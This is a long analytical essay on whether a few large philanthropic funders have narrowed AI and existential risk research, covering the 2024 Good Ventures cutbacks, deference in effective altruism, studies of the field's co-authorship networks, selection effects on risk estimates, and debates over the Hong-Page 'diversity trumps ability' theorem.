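The philosopher Bedessem (2019), in *Should we fund research randomly?*, objects that truly isolated projects are rarer than this picture suggests. When George Beadle and Edward Tatum studied the link between genes and enzymes in a bread mould in 1941, they chose to work with vitamins that also interested food companies. People outside genetics therefore had reason to value the experiment and some ability to judge it. Bedessem thinks such connections make a lottery unnecessarily crude. But he also criticises ordinary peer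 review, and would rather spread decisions among more people than leave them to one panel or to chance.

Avin's model fits existential risk philanthropy only loosely. It treats all researchers as equally able, and Avin says the results don't carry over to funders who choose people rather than projects. Grantmakers in this field often look for promising people. They can also seek out unusual projects, whereas the simulated funder waits for proposals. The model's most useful suggestion is that if funders were short-sighted, new grants would cluster near old ones, and reviewers would reject unfamiliar proposals because they couldn't judge them, not because they disagreed with them.

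### Deference in a small circle

People may also come to agree because they trust the same few colleagues. Cremer argued this in a 2020 EA Forum essay about what effective altruists call "value-alignment", a year before the paper with Kemp. The term has no settled definition, and Cremer found people using it to mean shared goals, shared worldviews or support for the movement. *What actually is "value-alignment"?*, a later forum post, argues that in practice it means accepting a particular package of views.

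In Cremer's account, people who want to do as much good as possible with limited money sensibly prefer to work with people who agree with them, because they waste less time arguing about basics. She thought three features of the movement turned this preference into a problem: its members were similar to begin with, they greatly admired intelligence, and a few central organisations held most of the money and prestige.

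In Cremer's account, members regard certain leaders as exceptionally clever and assume that these leaders have thought longest about which problems matter. Members therefore think it modest to move their own views towards the leaders' views. Someone puzzled by a leader's decision can't easily tell whether they disagree or have failed to understand, so they risk looking slow if they speak up. Small disagreements remain welcome and reassure everyone that debate is healthy. But leaders hear little criticism of their basic assumptions, and they choose the next grantees and employees.

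The essay relies mostly on what Cremer saw between 2015 and 2020, and she asked others to check whether their experience matched. Her best numbers come from surveys, including one from 2019 in which 81% of the effective altruists who responded leaned towards consequentialism, a far larger share than among philosophers. This shows that members agree, but it doesn't explain why. Cremer acknowledged that consequentialism might be correct. Consequentialists are also more likely to join a movement devoted to producing the best results, and they would agree with one another even if nobody deferred to anyone.

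Deference is often reasonable, too. A biologist who knows little about AI should probably give weight to people who have studied it for years. But deference is a problem when others count the biologist's opinion as independent support. If ten people adopt the same expert's estimate, a grantmaker who consults all ten has still heard only one independent estimate.

Deference would make people's opinions change after they joined the field, and again when a prominent person changed position. They would also agree about matters that didn't affect grants. Anonymous surveys wouldn't reveal much hidden dissent, because most people would sincerely hold the views they expressed in public. Detecting deference would require comparing researchers' estimates from before and after they talked to one another. New funders wouldn't help much if they recruited grantmakers from the same circle, and several AI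 safety funders already share staff and advisers.

### Subjects the donor won't fund

A donor can narrow a field more simply by declining to pay for a subject. All foundations decline some subjects, and they couldn't operate otherwise. The donor rather than the staff may set the limit, so a grantmaker may have to refuse a proposal they admire.

Industry offers the clearest examples of how the choice of subject can mislead even when every study is sound. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, call this "industrial distraction". Coca-Cola funded research on how inactivity contributes to obesity, and tobacco companies promoted research on how asbestos causes lung cancer. Both links are real, but someone reading the resulting literature would learn less about the harms of sugar and cigarettes. Google, Facebook and Twitter similarly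 funded or assisted research on nudging users away from bad content, which drew attention away from how the companies had designed their platforms. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) also reports that studies with industry ties favoured certain topics.

Those companies had products to protect, but a philanthropist without that motive can have a similar effect. A donor might pay for research on how to make AI systems obey instructions but not on whether companies should build them. The grantees might disagree fiercely about how to get obedience, and the field would look lively from inside, but it would produce little research on whether the systems should be built.

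When a donor excludes a subject, good and bad proposals on it would fail alike, and several established projects might lose their money around the date of the decision. This kind of narrowing should be the easiest to document, because foundations often publish their priorities. It should also be the easiest for another donor to reverse, because the researchers and their proposals already exist and could be funded within months. But when one funder provides more than half of the money, the others may be unable to support all of its former grantees.

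### Why the field may need a committed funder

Some of these arguments also count in favour of a large funder. The philosopher Adrian Currie argues in *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science* that existential risk research needs an unusual amount of scientific daring, which ordinary academic incentives discourage. Currie wrote the paper at the Cambridge centre with a grant from the Templeton World Charity Foundation, and republished it in 2024 in the same anthology as "Democratising Risk".

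Currie distinguishes "cold" searches, in which scientists work through ideas close to those they already have, from "hot" ones, in which they jump to distant ideas. Dinosaur research became hotter in 2017, when a new analysis challenged the division of dinosaurs into bird-hipped and lizard-hipped groups, which had stood for more than a century. Critics couldn't firmly restore the old family tree, and researchers could now seriously consider many explanations that the tree had ruled out.

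Currie thinks existential risks call for hot searches because most of the feared events have never happened. These events would involve many interacting systems, such as trade, climate and politics, which researchers can't study in isolation. Researchers also don't know whether they have thought of all the dangers, so working carefully outwards from familiar questions could leave a serious danger unexamined for decades.

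Academic careers discourage unconventional research. Scientists need their peers' approval to win grants and publish, and the best journals prefer work at the core of a discipline. A researcher may lose standing by even casually considering a disreputable idea. Currie also cites an estimate that three or four in every hundred British doctoral students will get a permanent university post, so few of them can risk a strange project that might fail.

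Currie lists centralised funding among the causes of this caution, because central funders tend to prefer large, safe projects. But most of the causes on the list apply to universities and public agencies. A philanthropist can ignore the journals, skip peer review and fund work that no university department would take on. AI safety research was work of this kind when Open Philanthropy began to support it in 2015, and academic panels would probably have rejected much of it.

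Research on how scientists choose projects supports this defence up to a point. In computer simulations, Kummerfeld and Kevin Zollman found that scientists left to themselves explore too little, and that encouraging risky, unpopular work can improve results. Carl Bergstrom, a biologist who co-wrote the paper on industrial distraction, similarly says in FQxI's *Risky Business* that "if you let scientists self-govern," they won't choose the most efficient rewards. Schweiger and colleagues cite a study of the life sciences in which programmes that rewarded long-term success produced more breakthroughs than short grants with fixed deliverables. One rich funder can wait for long-term results more easily than ten small funders that must each show results.

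More funders would also mean more applications. According to Schweiger and colleagues, a scientist typically spends 25 to 50 days on a proposal, and funders accept 10% to 25% of proposals. Applicants therefore spend 100 to 500 days on proposals for every project that is funded.

The defence depends on what the funder commits to. A funder that backs the same people and ideas for ten years creates an orthodoxy, and researchers who disagree with it face the incentives Currie complained about. Currie also points out that a community of cautious scientists can still search widely if they start far apart. One funder could preserve that spread by supporting rival groups. *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024) makes a similar recommendation, that funders ensure researchers approach important questions from several directions.

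In the toy case, the field would stay at 1 to 1 if a single funder split its budget equally between two teams of grantmakers with opposite tastes. It would still reach 8 to 1 with twenty funders if they all had the same tastes as the first.

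## Has it narrowed which views of AI risk get studied?

In 2024, Good Ventures, which supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money, openly stopped funding several kinds of work, including some on AI. This is the clearest evidence of narrowing. Evidence of subtler narrowing is much weaker, and some evidence suggests that the field has broadened.

### The 2024 withdrawal

In June 2024, Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding "a handful of sub-causes", which together made up less than 5% of its annual grants and less than 10% of any one focus area. By default, it would also take on no new causes in the near term. The foundation said its leaders were stretched too thin and wanted to concentrate on work they felt "more bought in" to. It added that Open Philanthropy's staff hadn't made the decision and that the decision didn't reflect the value of the grantees' work.

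Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, shared the news on the EA Forum in a post titled *Linkpost* and apologised to the grantees. He gave research on whether digital minds could deserve moral consideration, which his staff had wanted to explore, as an example of what would go unfunded. He also called such heavy reliance on one funder "a structural risk". Forum users asked for a full list of the abandoned areas and had to piece together a partial one themselves. It included the welfare of wild animals and of invertebrates such as shrimp.

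In the comments, Moskovitz said he thought all the abandoned areas were valuable in expectation, but that each took energy, attention and political influence as well as money. Critics also held him responsible for whatever his grantees did later. In 2019 he had funded a group that went on to support a controversial district attorney in San Francisco. People there still resented him for it, although the grant was for unrelated work and he hadn't voted for the man.

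Moskovitz first wrote that research on digital minds encouraged people to think AI safety was about conscious machines turning on humanity. When readers misunderstood the comment, he took back part of it, then explained that he did care about digital minds but wanted a different funder to pay for the work and defend it.

Moskovitz was blunter about the rationality community, a network centred on the forum LessWrong whose members try to reason more clearly and worried about AI early. They try to judge an idea separately from its author's other opinions, and he thought this habit attracted people with fringe views. "I don't want to be responsible for that community anymore," he wrote, even if supporting it did more good than harm. He had no time to assess every grantee himself, and said he didn't trust Open Philanthropy's judgement enough to leave the assessments to its staff.

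Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, lost its funding. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, objected that Good Ventures wasn't simply choosing fewer causes, since it still supported AI safety and Lightcone worked on that. He called the policy a "blacklist" of methods, associations and conclusions. He also said that Open Philanthropy's staff had discouraged him for years from building grant programmes that could bring in other donors, though he conceded that their refusal to pay for one was "not a crazy decision". Moskovitz replied that he'd had to make broad cuts. He accepted, based on Habryka's account of how Open Philanthropy's staff felt, that "there is empirically a chilling effect from my decisions", and said he had not intended one.

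This is much better evidence than the dispute over "Democratising Risk", because the donor stated his objections himself, whereas scholars in that dispute guessed what a donor might dislike. He objected mostly to the burden and associations that came with the funding, not to anyone's conclusions about AI, but a researcher who wanted to study digital minds lost the grant regardless of the donor's reasons. The 5% figure is not reassuring either, because a new subject may get all of its money from a fraction of a percent of a large foundation's budget.

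The narrowing was also partly temporary. On 1 October 2025, about sixteen months after the withdrawal, Berger reported that Good Ventures would again consider recommendations on digital minds. It would also consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work, case by case. Researchers could have found other jobs in the meantime.

### A list of gaps

Benjamin Todd, a founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compiled the fullest public list of what Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures weren't funding. He first posted it in December 2024, just after helping to recommend grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The list, in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI* (Todd, 2025), uses his own categories rather than the funders'. The last column of the table is a judgement about whether each funding gap excludes a distinct view of AI risk.

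| Work with little or no funding | Likely reason | Distinct view of AI risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Digital sentience; regulation of explosive economic growth | Good Ventures' limits | Yes |
| Agent foundations | Below Open Philanthropy's bar | Yes |
| Rationality community | Good Ventures' limits | Partly |
| Republican-leaning think tanks | Good Ventures' limits | Partly |
| High-school outreach | Not stated | No |
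| Technical safety nonprofits | Too few grantmaking staff | No |
| Think tanks outside the US | Many don't want to appear influenced by an American funder | No |
| Political campaigns | Foundations can't contribute to them | No |
| Nuclear security | Less cost-effective on average than AI grants | No, a different risk |

Agent foundations is theoretical work on how goal-directed systems reason. The rationality community row includes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. The institute expects superintelligence built with current methods to kill everyone. This is a minority view of how hard the problem is, and the institute has held it since before most of the field existed. But Good Ventures also stopped funding LessWrong, where people argue for many other views.

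Todd guessed that groups in the affected categories had access to only about a quarter of the philanthropic money for AI safety. He estimated that the funding bar in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's round was 1.5 to 3 times higher for them than for other applicants. The fund had planned to give $5 million to $15 million, but it gave more than $19 million and still couldn't fill all the funding gaps.

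The gap in conservative policy work is well documented. Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) acknowledges that some conservative groups that might do useful work on AI policy "may not be a good fit for Good Ventures". When forum users in *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?* asked for examples of right-of-centre policy work that Open Philanthropy had funded, one reply cited a Norwegian think tank's work on foreign aid. A better example would have been the Foundation for American Innovation, which Todd's list implies had once received money. Open Philanthropy's staff have also said they could find other donors for conservative AI policy work and were short of good projects rather than money. Good Ventures' reluctance could still have contributed to that shortage if groups that expected a refusal never got started.

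The most instructive gap is in technical safety, because Open Philanthropy underfunded it despite favouring it. Open Philanthropy admitted that it had been slow to act on the view that more capable AI made technical research more worthwhile, and that it was "playing catch-up". Todd attributed the underfunding partly to difficulty hiring grantmakers. If a staff shortage can leave even a favoured subject underfunded, then a lack of funding is weak evidence of prejudice against a subject unless someone can also show why it wasn't funded.

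### A close-knit field in a divided literature

Lists of gaps also can't show whether the researchers who do get grants think alike. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied how the AI safety community forms and sustains itself. They examined its web forums, career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions. They concluded that people drawn to effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk had merged into one "epistemic community" with shared values and ways of producing knowledge.

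The study opens with the example of a student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, takes a job at an AI company to reduce the danger and spends evenings reading safety papers on the community's forums. The student realises only later how much one community has influenced every step. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), a proposed code of research standards, cites the study as an ethnography that points to heavy reliance on reputation and a risk of monoculture.

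The study supports Cremer's picture of a circle whose members learn from the same few sources, but it is less useful for judging donors' influence. Ahmed and colleagues chose places where the community gathers and deliberately left out parallel communities, so they were likely to find cohesion. They say that FTX's Future Fund paid for much of the community's growth in 2022, but that the community was "still going strong" after the fund collapsed. Its outlook evidently didn't depend on that one donor, although Open Philanthropy was still covering many of its costs.

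Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped who writes papers together in AI safety and AI ethics. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on either subject from 102,329 papers at twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. They counted work on loss of control, existential risk and technical robustness as safety, and work on present harms such as biased software as ethics. The map leaves out authors with only one paper in the sample. About 83% of the collaborations were between authors in the same field, significantly more than in randomised versions of the network.

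Their other results make the divide look smaller:

- The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between the two camps. But when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 53%. Most of this dependence on a few people comes from the general structure of the network, not from a rift between safety and ethics.
- Within five steps of co-authorship, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other, compared with 21.5% under random labels.
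- Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% had work that matched both sets of keywords.

Roytburg and Miller collected no data on funding, and they excluded the preprints and forum posts in which much existential risk research first appears. But they found 2,959 papers purely on ethics and 2,874 purely on safety, so the philanthropists' preference for safety hasn't prevented a literature of about the same size from developing with different assumptions. Any narrowing by donors would be within the safety research.

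Researchers' accounts suggest that much of the pressure comes from sources other than donors. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them about research that collects data directly from people, such as experiments and interviews. They recruited mainly through a conference on safe and ethical AI. Technical researchers worked across disciplines less than the others. Compared with researchers who leaned towards social science, they also saw less advantage in studying people over running automated tests.

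Respondents rated what held such studies back on a scale from 0 to 4. Lack of time averaged 2.6, lack of funding 2.3, and harm to their careers only 0.9. Technical researchers and social scientists reported similar trouble with funding, which we would not expect if funders simply favoured the technical side. Cost is a more obvious explanation. One interviewee lost a major grant and had to abandon a study costing about $300,000, while another estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000. Almost any donor who counted papers per dollar would end up funding more computational papers.

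The interviews also include a clear case of self-censorship. A doctoral student described trying to "shoehorn in the things that I think are important" while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research. The student was hiding these interests from a supervisor who wanted better benchmark scores, not from a foundation. A governance researcher complained that "the safety groups have money and presence" at the conference. These remarks show that both pressures exist, but a small group of volunteers can't show how common either is.

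### Two slower catastrophes

If the field were closed to rival accounts of AI catastrophe, those accounts should have trouble finding an audience. In the standard account, a very capable system escapes control and disaster follows quickly. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this risk "decisive" and distinguishes it from an "accumulative" risk.

In the accumulative version, many ordinary AI systems each do limited damage by manipulating people, opening security holes, spying on citizens, destabilising markets or infringing rights. Each kind of damage makes the others worse. Widespread convincing fake videos, for instance, make it harder for a society to agree on how to respond to a financial crisis. The world becomes less resilient until it collapses under a shock it might once have survived. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, the shock is an AI-driven cyberattack that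 cuts off power on three continents. Fragile markets crash, people don't believe official information, riots spread, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, anticipates the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed. This explains how a collapse could spread everywhere, but not why the survivors would never rebuild, and a collapse with survivors is existential only if they never do. Kasirzadeh also treats the theory's complexity as an advantage because it calls for better monitoring. But nobody yet knows how to estimate the probability of such a chain of events, which Kasirzadeh lists as an open problem.

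In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a catastrophe that could happen without a final shock, a single breakthrough or a hostile machine. People have influence over economies, cultures and governments partly because these systems need people to run them. As AI takes over more of the work, ordinary incentives could gradually erode that influence. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents one version of this story as a flowchart: capable AI comes into wide use, people lose economically viable jobs, and eventually they can't afford to survive.

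Both accounts contradict the view that Cremer and Kemp thought funders favoured, and both found readers quickly. *Philosophical Studies*, a mainstream journal, accepted Kasirzadeh's paper. The flowchart appeared within months of "Gradual Disempowerment". By August 2026, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) had treated such scenarios as a new class of existential risk theory and criticised both papers in detail. One technical researcher interviewed by Bo and colleagues wanted indicators to track human disempowerment. This interest in modelling and measuring the idea suggests that researchers did not find it unwelcome.

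It is unclear who paid for either paper, so their success doesn't show that the main funders welcomed them. A philosopher with a university salary can write a theoretical paper without a foundation grant, but the simulations and monitoring systems that Kasirzadeh proposes would need staff and years of support. Whether anyone funds that work would be better evidence of funders' attitudes than the papers' reception is.

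The timing also gives the critics some support. Liu, Lauta and Maas proposed a framework built on society's vulnerabilities in 2018, and it attracted little attention at first. Donors may have contributed to the delay, but events may have too, because it became much easier to imagine AI gradually taking over people's roles once many people were using chatbots at work.

### Who stays to estimate the risk

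Estimates of AI risk could be too high even in a field open to every theory. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, argued in 2023 that selection inflates them. People who find the case for AI risk convincing tend to stay in the field, refine the case and pass it on, while those who find it weak move on to something else and rarely write down why. Newcomers therefore meet many polished arguments for the danger and few against it.

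Some invented numbers show how large the effect could be. Suppose that 100 people look into AI risk. Fifty of them put the chance of catastrophe at 1%, thirty at 5% and twenty at 30%, for an average of 8%. Then suppose that a tenth of the first group, a fifth of the second and four fifths of the third go on to work in the field:

| Estimate | Looked into AI risk | Joined the field |
|---:|---:|---:|
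| 1% | 50 | 5 |
| 5% | 30 | 6 |
| 30% | 20 | 16 |
| **Average estimate** | **8%** | **19%** |

A survey of the 27 researchers would find an average estimate more than twice as high as among everyone who had considered the question. This gap would arise without anyone changing their mind or any donor acting. Grants could widen it by paying people who are already convinced to spend years developing their case, while sceptics work on theirs in their spare time.

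The same could be said of almost any field that studies a danger, such as volcanology, because people who think the danger is serious are more likely to join. The researchers who stay learn more than those who leave, so some of the difference in their views may reflect knowledge. Selection can also work in the other direction, since someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone may refuse to work at an AI company. Sempere's argument is a good reason to discount the field's average estimate, but to know by how much, someone would have to ask the people who considered the arguments and left.

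Selection can affect assumptions as well as numbers. Drexler, a pioneer of nanotechnology who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, complains that AI safety researchers assume any sufficiently capable AI will resemble an animal. Unlike animals, AI systems did not evolve to struggle for survival as single creatures with a single point of view. In Drexler's view, this assumption has placed the field's problems "in a dangerously narrow frame". If Drexler is right, the field studies too few possibilities because researchers took an idea for granted, not because of a donor's wishes.

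### Grants to people who disagree

Open Philanthropy has funded people who reject its views. Its *Princeton University AI R&D Benchmark* records $863,143 for a project led by Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist well known for doubting predictions that AI will soon become uncontrollable. Staff have said that hundreds of its grantees disagree with basic premises of its work on catastrophic risk, including some who doubt that AI poses a catastrophic risk.

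These grants are evidence against a simple loyalty test. But Narayanan's project was to build a test of how well AI systems can do AI research, and it answered a public call for proposals to measure what AI agents can do, which Open Philanthropy already wanted to know. Paying a sceptic to answer the funder's question is good practice, because a sceptic is less likely to exaggerate the result, but it differs from paying a sceptic to ask whether the funder has the wrong question. A count of the hundreds of dissenters would be more informative if it separated those paid to answer the funder's questions from those paid to challenge them.

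The 2023 call for a pause in AI development is further evidence that the field is open to different views. Roytburg and Miller cite the broad support for it as common ground between the safety and ethics camps. The call came from the Future of Life Institute, which has its own backers, rather than from the field's largest donor, so the episode also supports the case for having several donors.

### Bias or weak proposals?

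A clean test of bias would compare approval rates for proposals of equal quality that take different views of AI risk. Outsiders can't run it because funders publish the grants they make but not the proposals they reject. Suppose a database lists 90 grants for conventional projects and 10 for unorthodox ones. The same list would result if the funder received 900 conventional and 100 unorthodox proposals and approved 10% of each, or if it received 450 of each and approved 20% of the conventional ones and about 2% of the unorthodox ones.

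Even the approval rates wouldn't settle the matter, since the unorthodox proposals might have been worse. New subjects often attract inexperienced applicants and have few established methods.

Economists who study discrimination sometimes get around this problem by looking at borderline cases. If a funder rejects work on a subject only because it is weak, the rejected projects should look worse than the least promising ones it accepts. There is some evidence of this kind on Good Ventures' exclusions, and it counts against the quality explanation. Open Philanthropy told prospective donors that it could typically recommend AI safety grants 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal ones, in part because Good Ventures turned down some outstanding opportunities. Todd reached a similar conclusion from his work for a different fund. Moskovitz said he would rather "leave potential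 value on the table" than keep paying for work he didn't want to answer for.

Those multiples should be discounted somewhat, because Open Philanthropy was trying to attract donors and everyone making the estimates belonged to the same small circle. Open Philanthropy's figure also includes the benefits of having more varied funders, such as being able to give a European think tank the European money it needs. But the donor, the donor's advisers and an outside recommender all agree that Good Ventures passed up good work, even though the donor had the most reason to deny it.

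Nothing comparable exists for the proposals that Open Philanthropy's own staff rejected. Todd says only that most agent foundations work fell below their bar "for whatever reason", and that the staff can make mistakes. Poor quality would explain those rejections just as well as bias would.

Telling bias from poor quality would require reviewers with different outlooks to grade the same rejected proposals without knowing the funder's decision. Applicants and funders would both have to agree, and funders may see little to gain. Moskovitz wrote in the 2024 thread that he would "choose to be less legible" because effective altruists tended to turn each new piece of information into another line of attack.

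## Would a more diverse field reach better answers?

Narrow funding would have made the field's answers worse only if a broader field would have reached better ones. Cremer and Kemp think it would. They argue that a varied group of problem-solvers is more accurate than a uniform one, even if its members are individually less accurate, and that democracy should therefore make fewer mistakes in the long run than other ways of deciding. This claim, which is separate from the question of who funds research, relies on a famous result by Lu Hong and Scott Page and on how the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2013) used it to defend democracy.

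### Random teams against the best individuals

Hong and Page's *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004) pits two teams of simulated problem-solvers against each other. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, reran the contest as follows:

- The possible answers to a problem are 2,000 points around a loop. Each has a random height from 1 to 100, and higher points are better answers.
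- A solver has three different step lengths, each between 1 and 12. It tries them in turn, moves whenever a step leads to a higher point, and stops when none of the three does. There are 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 possible solvers.
- A team works as a relay. Each member starts where the last one got stuck, and the team stops when nobody can improve the answer.

A team of the nine solvers with the best individual scores reached an average height of 92.53. A team of nine solvers picked at random reached 94.82 and did better than the first team on 97.6% of 1,000 random landscapes.

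The best solvers lost because they were too alike. On one landscape, all nine used steps of 4 and 12, and the group had only five different step lengths, so its members tended to get stuck in the same places. A group of nine random solvers would have about eleven of the twelve possible lengths on average.

Hong and Page also proved a theorem, now known as "diversity trumps ability", that a random team almost always beats a team of the best individuals under certain conditions. Page's popular version gives four. The problem must be too hard for any one solver to get right every time. All the solvers must be fairly capable. Wherever one gets stuck short of the best answer, another must be able to make progress. The pool of solvers must be large, and the team must have more than a handful of members.

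*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega 2023) lists several more conditions that the proof needs. All solvers must rank the answers in the same order, with no ties. No solver may ever make an answer worse, and any number of copies of one solver must do no better than a single copy.

### Thompson's criticism and the replies

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that the theorem is trivial once its conditions are stated plainly. Suppose there are six solvers, and one is the best. We roll a die fifty times to pick a team of fifty, which will almost certainly include all six. We then roll it 10,000 times and take the best fifty from that pool, which gives us fifty copies of the best solver. By assumption, fifty copies do no better than one, and the best solver sometimes fails. All six together never fail, so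 the random team wins because it contains the best solver and the five others. The theorem doesn't help an employer choose fifty people from a thousand applicants, because applicants don't come in large numbers of identical copies.

Thompson also found a mistake in the theorem. The original conditions allowed two answers to be equally good, so a solver could switch between them without improving anything. Ruling out ties repairs the theorem. Page replied that Thompson's counterexample broke a condition stated in his book, but Romaniega points out that the book's wording has the same gap.

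A third objection, from Thompson, was that randomness, which often improves computer algorithms, explained the random team's success in the simulation better than diversity did. Teams that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure did worse than the median of 200 random teams.

Grim and colleagues have a good answer to this. Hong and Page's measure of diversity compares solvers position by position, so a solver with steps of 1, 2 and 3 counts as completely different from one with steps of 3, 1 and 2, though both use the same steps. When Grim and colleagues instead built teams to cover as many step lengths as possible, without any randomness, those teams beat the random ones. In *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017), Kuehn goes further, calling Thompson's mathematical criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to whether the theorem is valid, though he thinks the discussion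 of randomness is valuable.

Thompson seems right that the theorem shows very little, and Grim and colleagues seem right that variety produced the result in the simulation. But they also found that the result is fragile. On a random landscape, a solver's success on one problem doesn't predict its success on the next, so the "best" solvers are merely lucky. When Grim and colleagues made the landscapes smoother, so that neighbouring answers had similar values, the same solvers did well on one problem after another, as we would expect of experts. Beyond a certain smoothness, the team of best solvers overtook the random team. Its lead was tiny (0.760 to 0.756 in one case) and vanished when solvers could choose from a wider range of step lengths.

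Other models give conflicting answers about when diversity helps. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* reports that ability tends to matter more in hard technical problems, while Misiurewicz gives an example in which diversity matters more as problems get harder. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, tried to replicate the result and concluded that such models can't establish if and when diversity beats ability. None of this undermines the philosopher Conor Mayo-Wilson's more modest lesson that choosing the best individuals doesn't always produce the best team.

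### Does the model fit existential risk?

Every solver in the simulation can see whether a new answer is better than the old one. A team working on a safety technique may be in roughly that position, since it can test whether an AI system cheats less often than before. Researchers estimating the probability of human extinction have no such test. If one says 2% and another says 20%, nobody can check which estimate is better, so they cannot take turns improving on each other's answers as the solvers do.

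The theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on what makes one answer better than another. Cremer and Kemp's main complaint is that people disagree about what a good future would be, and they want the field to recruit people with different values. The theorem they use to support their case doesn't cover that kind of disagreement.

Landemore took the theorem further, arguing that nobody can predict which problems a government will face, so nobody knows whose way of thinking will be useful. The easiest way to get enough variety is therefore to include everyone, or to choose people at random when the group has to be small. Landemore warned that the argument was "purely a priori" and that more work was needed to show when it applied to real democracies. Cremer and Kemp left out this warning, though they cited promising experiments in public deliberation.

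*Cognitive Diversity, Binary Decisions, and Epistemic Democracy* (Weymark 2015) shows that the theorem also can't apply to yes-or-no decisions, such as a referendum on banning AI. The theorem requires every solver to fail sometimes, which with only two options means that everyone who starts at the wrong answer stays there. But it also requires at least one solver to move away from the wrong answer, and both requirements can't be met at once.

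Romaniega shows how easily the conclusion can be reversed. In a rival theorem, one member of the diverse team replaces one answer with a worse one. Two members can then keep undoing each other's changes, so the discussion never reaches the best answer, while a more uniform team that never makes such a mistake always does. Romaniega doesn't claim that we can learn anything about real societies from this. *Democracy Isn't That Smart (But We Can Make It Smarter)* (2016) also argues that Hong and Page's results suggest some undemocratic arrangements would make better decisions than democracy. "Democratising Risk" should have stated its claim about diversity much more cautiously.

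### When wrong guesses cancel out

A simpler piece of mathematics makes a better case for diversity. Page, in *Making the Difference*, applies the idea to prediction as well as problem-solving. If a group's forecast is the average of its members' guesses, then:

group's squared error = average individual squared error − variance of the guesses

The variance is the average squared distance between each guess and the group's average. The equation always holds, whatever the guesses are. Suppose the true answer is 10:

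| Guesses | Group's average | Average individual squared error | Variance | Group's squared error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 6 and 16 | 11 | 26 | 25 | 1 |
| 12 and 13 | 12.5 | 6.5 | 0.25 | 6.25 |
| 14 and 24 | 19 | 106 | 25 | 81 |
| 6 and 26 | 16 | 136 | 100 | 36 |

The people who guessed 12 and 13 are each much more accurate than those who guessed 6 and 16, but their average is less accurate. Both guessed too high, so averaging barely helps, whereas the errors in 6 and 16 are in opposite directions and nearly cancel out.

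The third pair has the same variance as the first but does far worse, because both members share a large bias, and averaging only removes errors that point in different directions. The last pair is the most varied and still does badly. Landemore wrote that one more unit of diversity reduces the group's error as much as one more unit of ability. Romaniega objects that nobody can change the diversity of a set of guesses on its own, because changing a guess alters both terms. Page has acknowledged elsewhere that choosing the most diverse group makes even less sense than choosing the most accurate individuals.

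For existential risk, the important question is whether the researchers share a bias. Sempere argues that sceptics leave the field, which is one way such a bias could arise. Recruiting from more countries wouldn't correct it if every recruit already found the case for AI risk convincing. Adding estimates from people who considered the case and rejected it might correct it, but only if the field's average estimate of the risk is too high. If the average is too low, their estimates would lower it further.

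### Splitting up the work

Researchers can also benefit from pursuing different ideas even when they agree about which is the most promising. The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) that a community of scientists who all choose the approach most likely to succeed may do worse than one whose members divide their efforts among several.

A research community can do better when some of its members work on an approach that everyone considers inferior. Suppose ten researchers can choose between two approaches to a problem. If all ten work on approach A, it has a 70% chance of success. If only seven do, the chance falls just to 65%, because the last few people add little. The other three could give approach B a 30% chance. If the two approaches succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.35 × 0.70, or about 75%, compared with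 70% when everyone works on A.

Kitcher pointed out that ambition can split researchers between approaches without any planning. If colleagues share the credit for a success equally, a researcher on approach A can expect about 9% of the credit for a discovery (65% divided by seven), while one on approach B can expect 10%. A dominant funder could remove the incentive to work on B by paying only for the approach it considers best. It could also create the split deliberately by paying three people to work on B.

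The philosopher Kevin Zollman simulated how a community can stop investigating too soon, using a contest between two treatments like Holman and Bruner's but without the drug company. If everyone hears about every result at once, a run of unlucky results can lead them all to drop the better treatment, and then nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. If each scientist hears from only a few colleagues, some keep testing it for longer. The community then reaches the right answer more often but takes more time.

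Zollman's historical example was research on stomach ulcers. Early in the twentieth century, some doctors suspected that bacteria caused ulcers. In 1954 a large study found no bacteria in the stomach, and most researchers abandoned the idea. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s, showed that it was right for most ulcers, and later won a Nobel Prize. Researchers lost about thirty years because they trusted one influential study.

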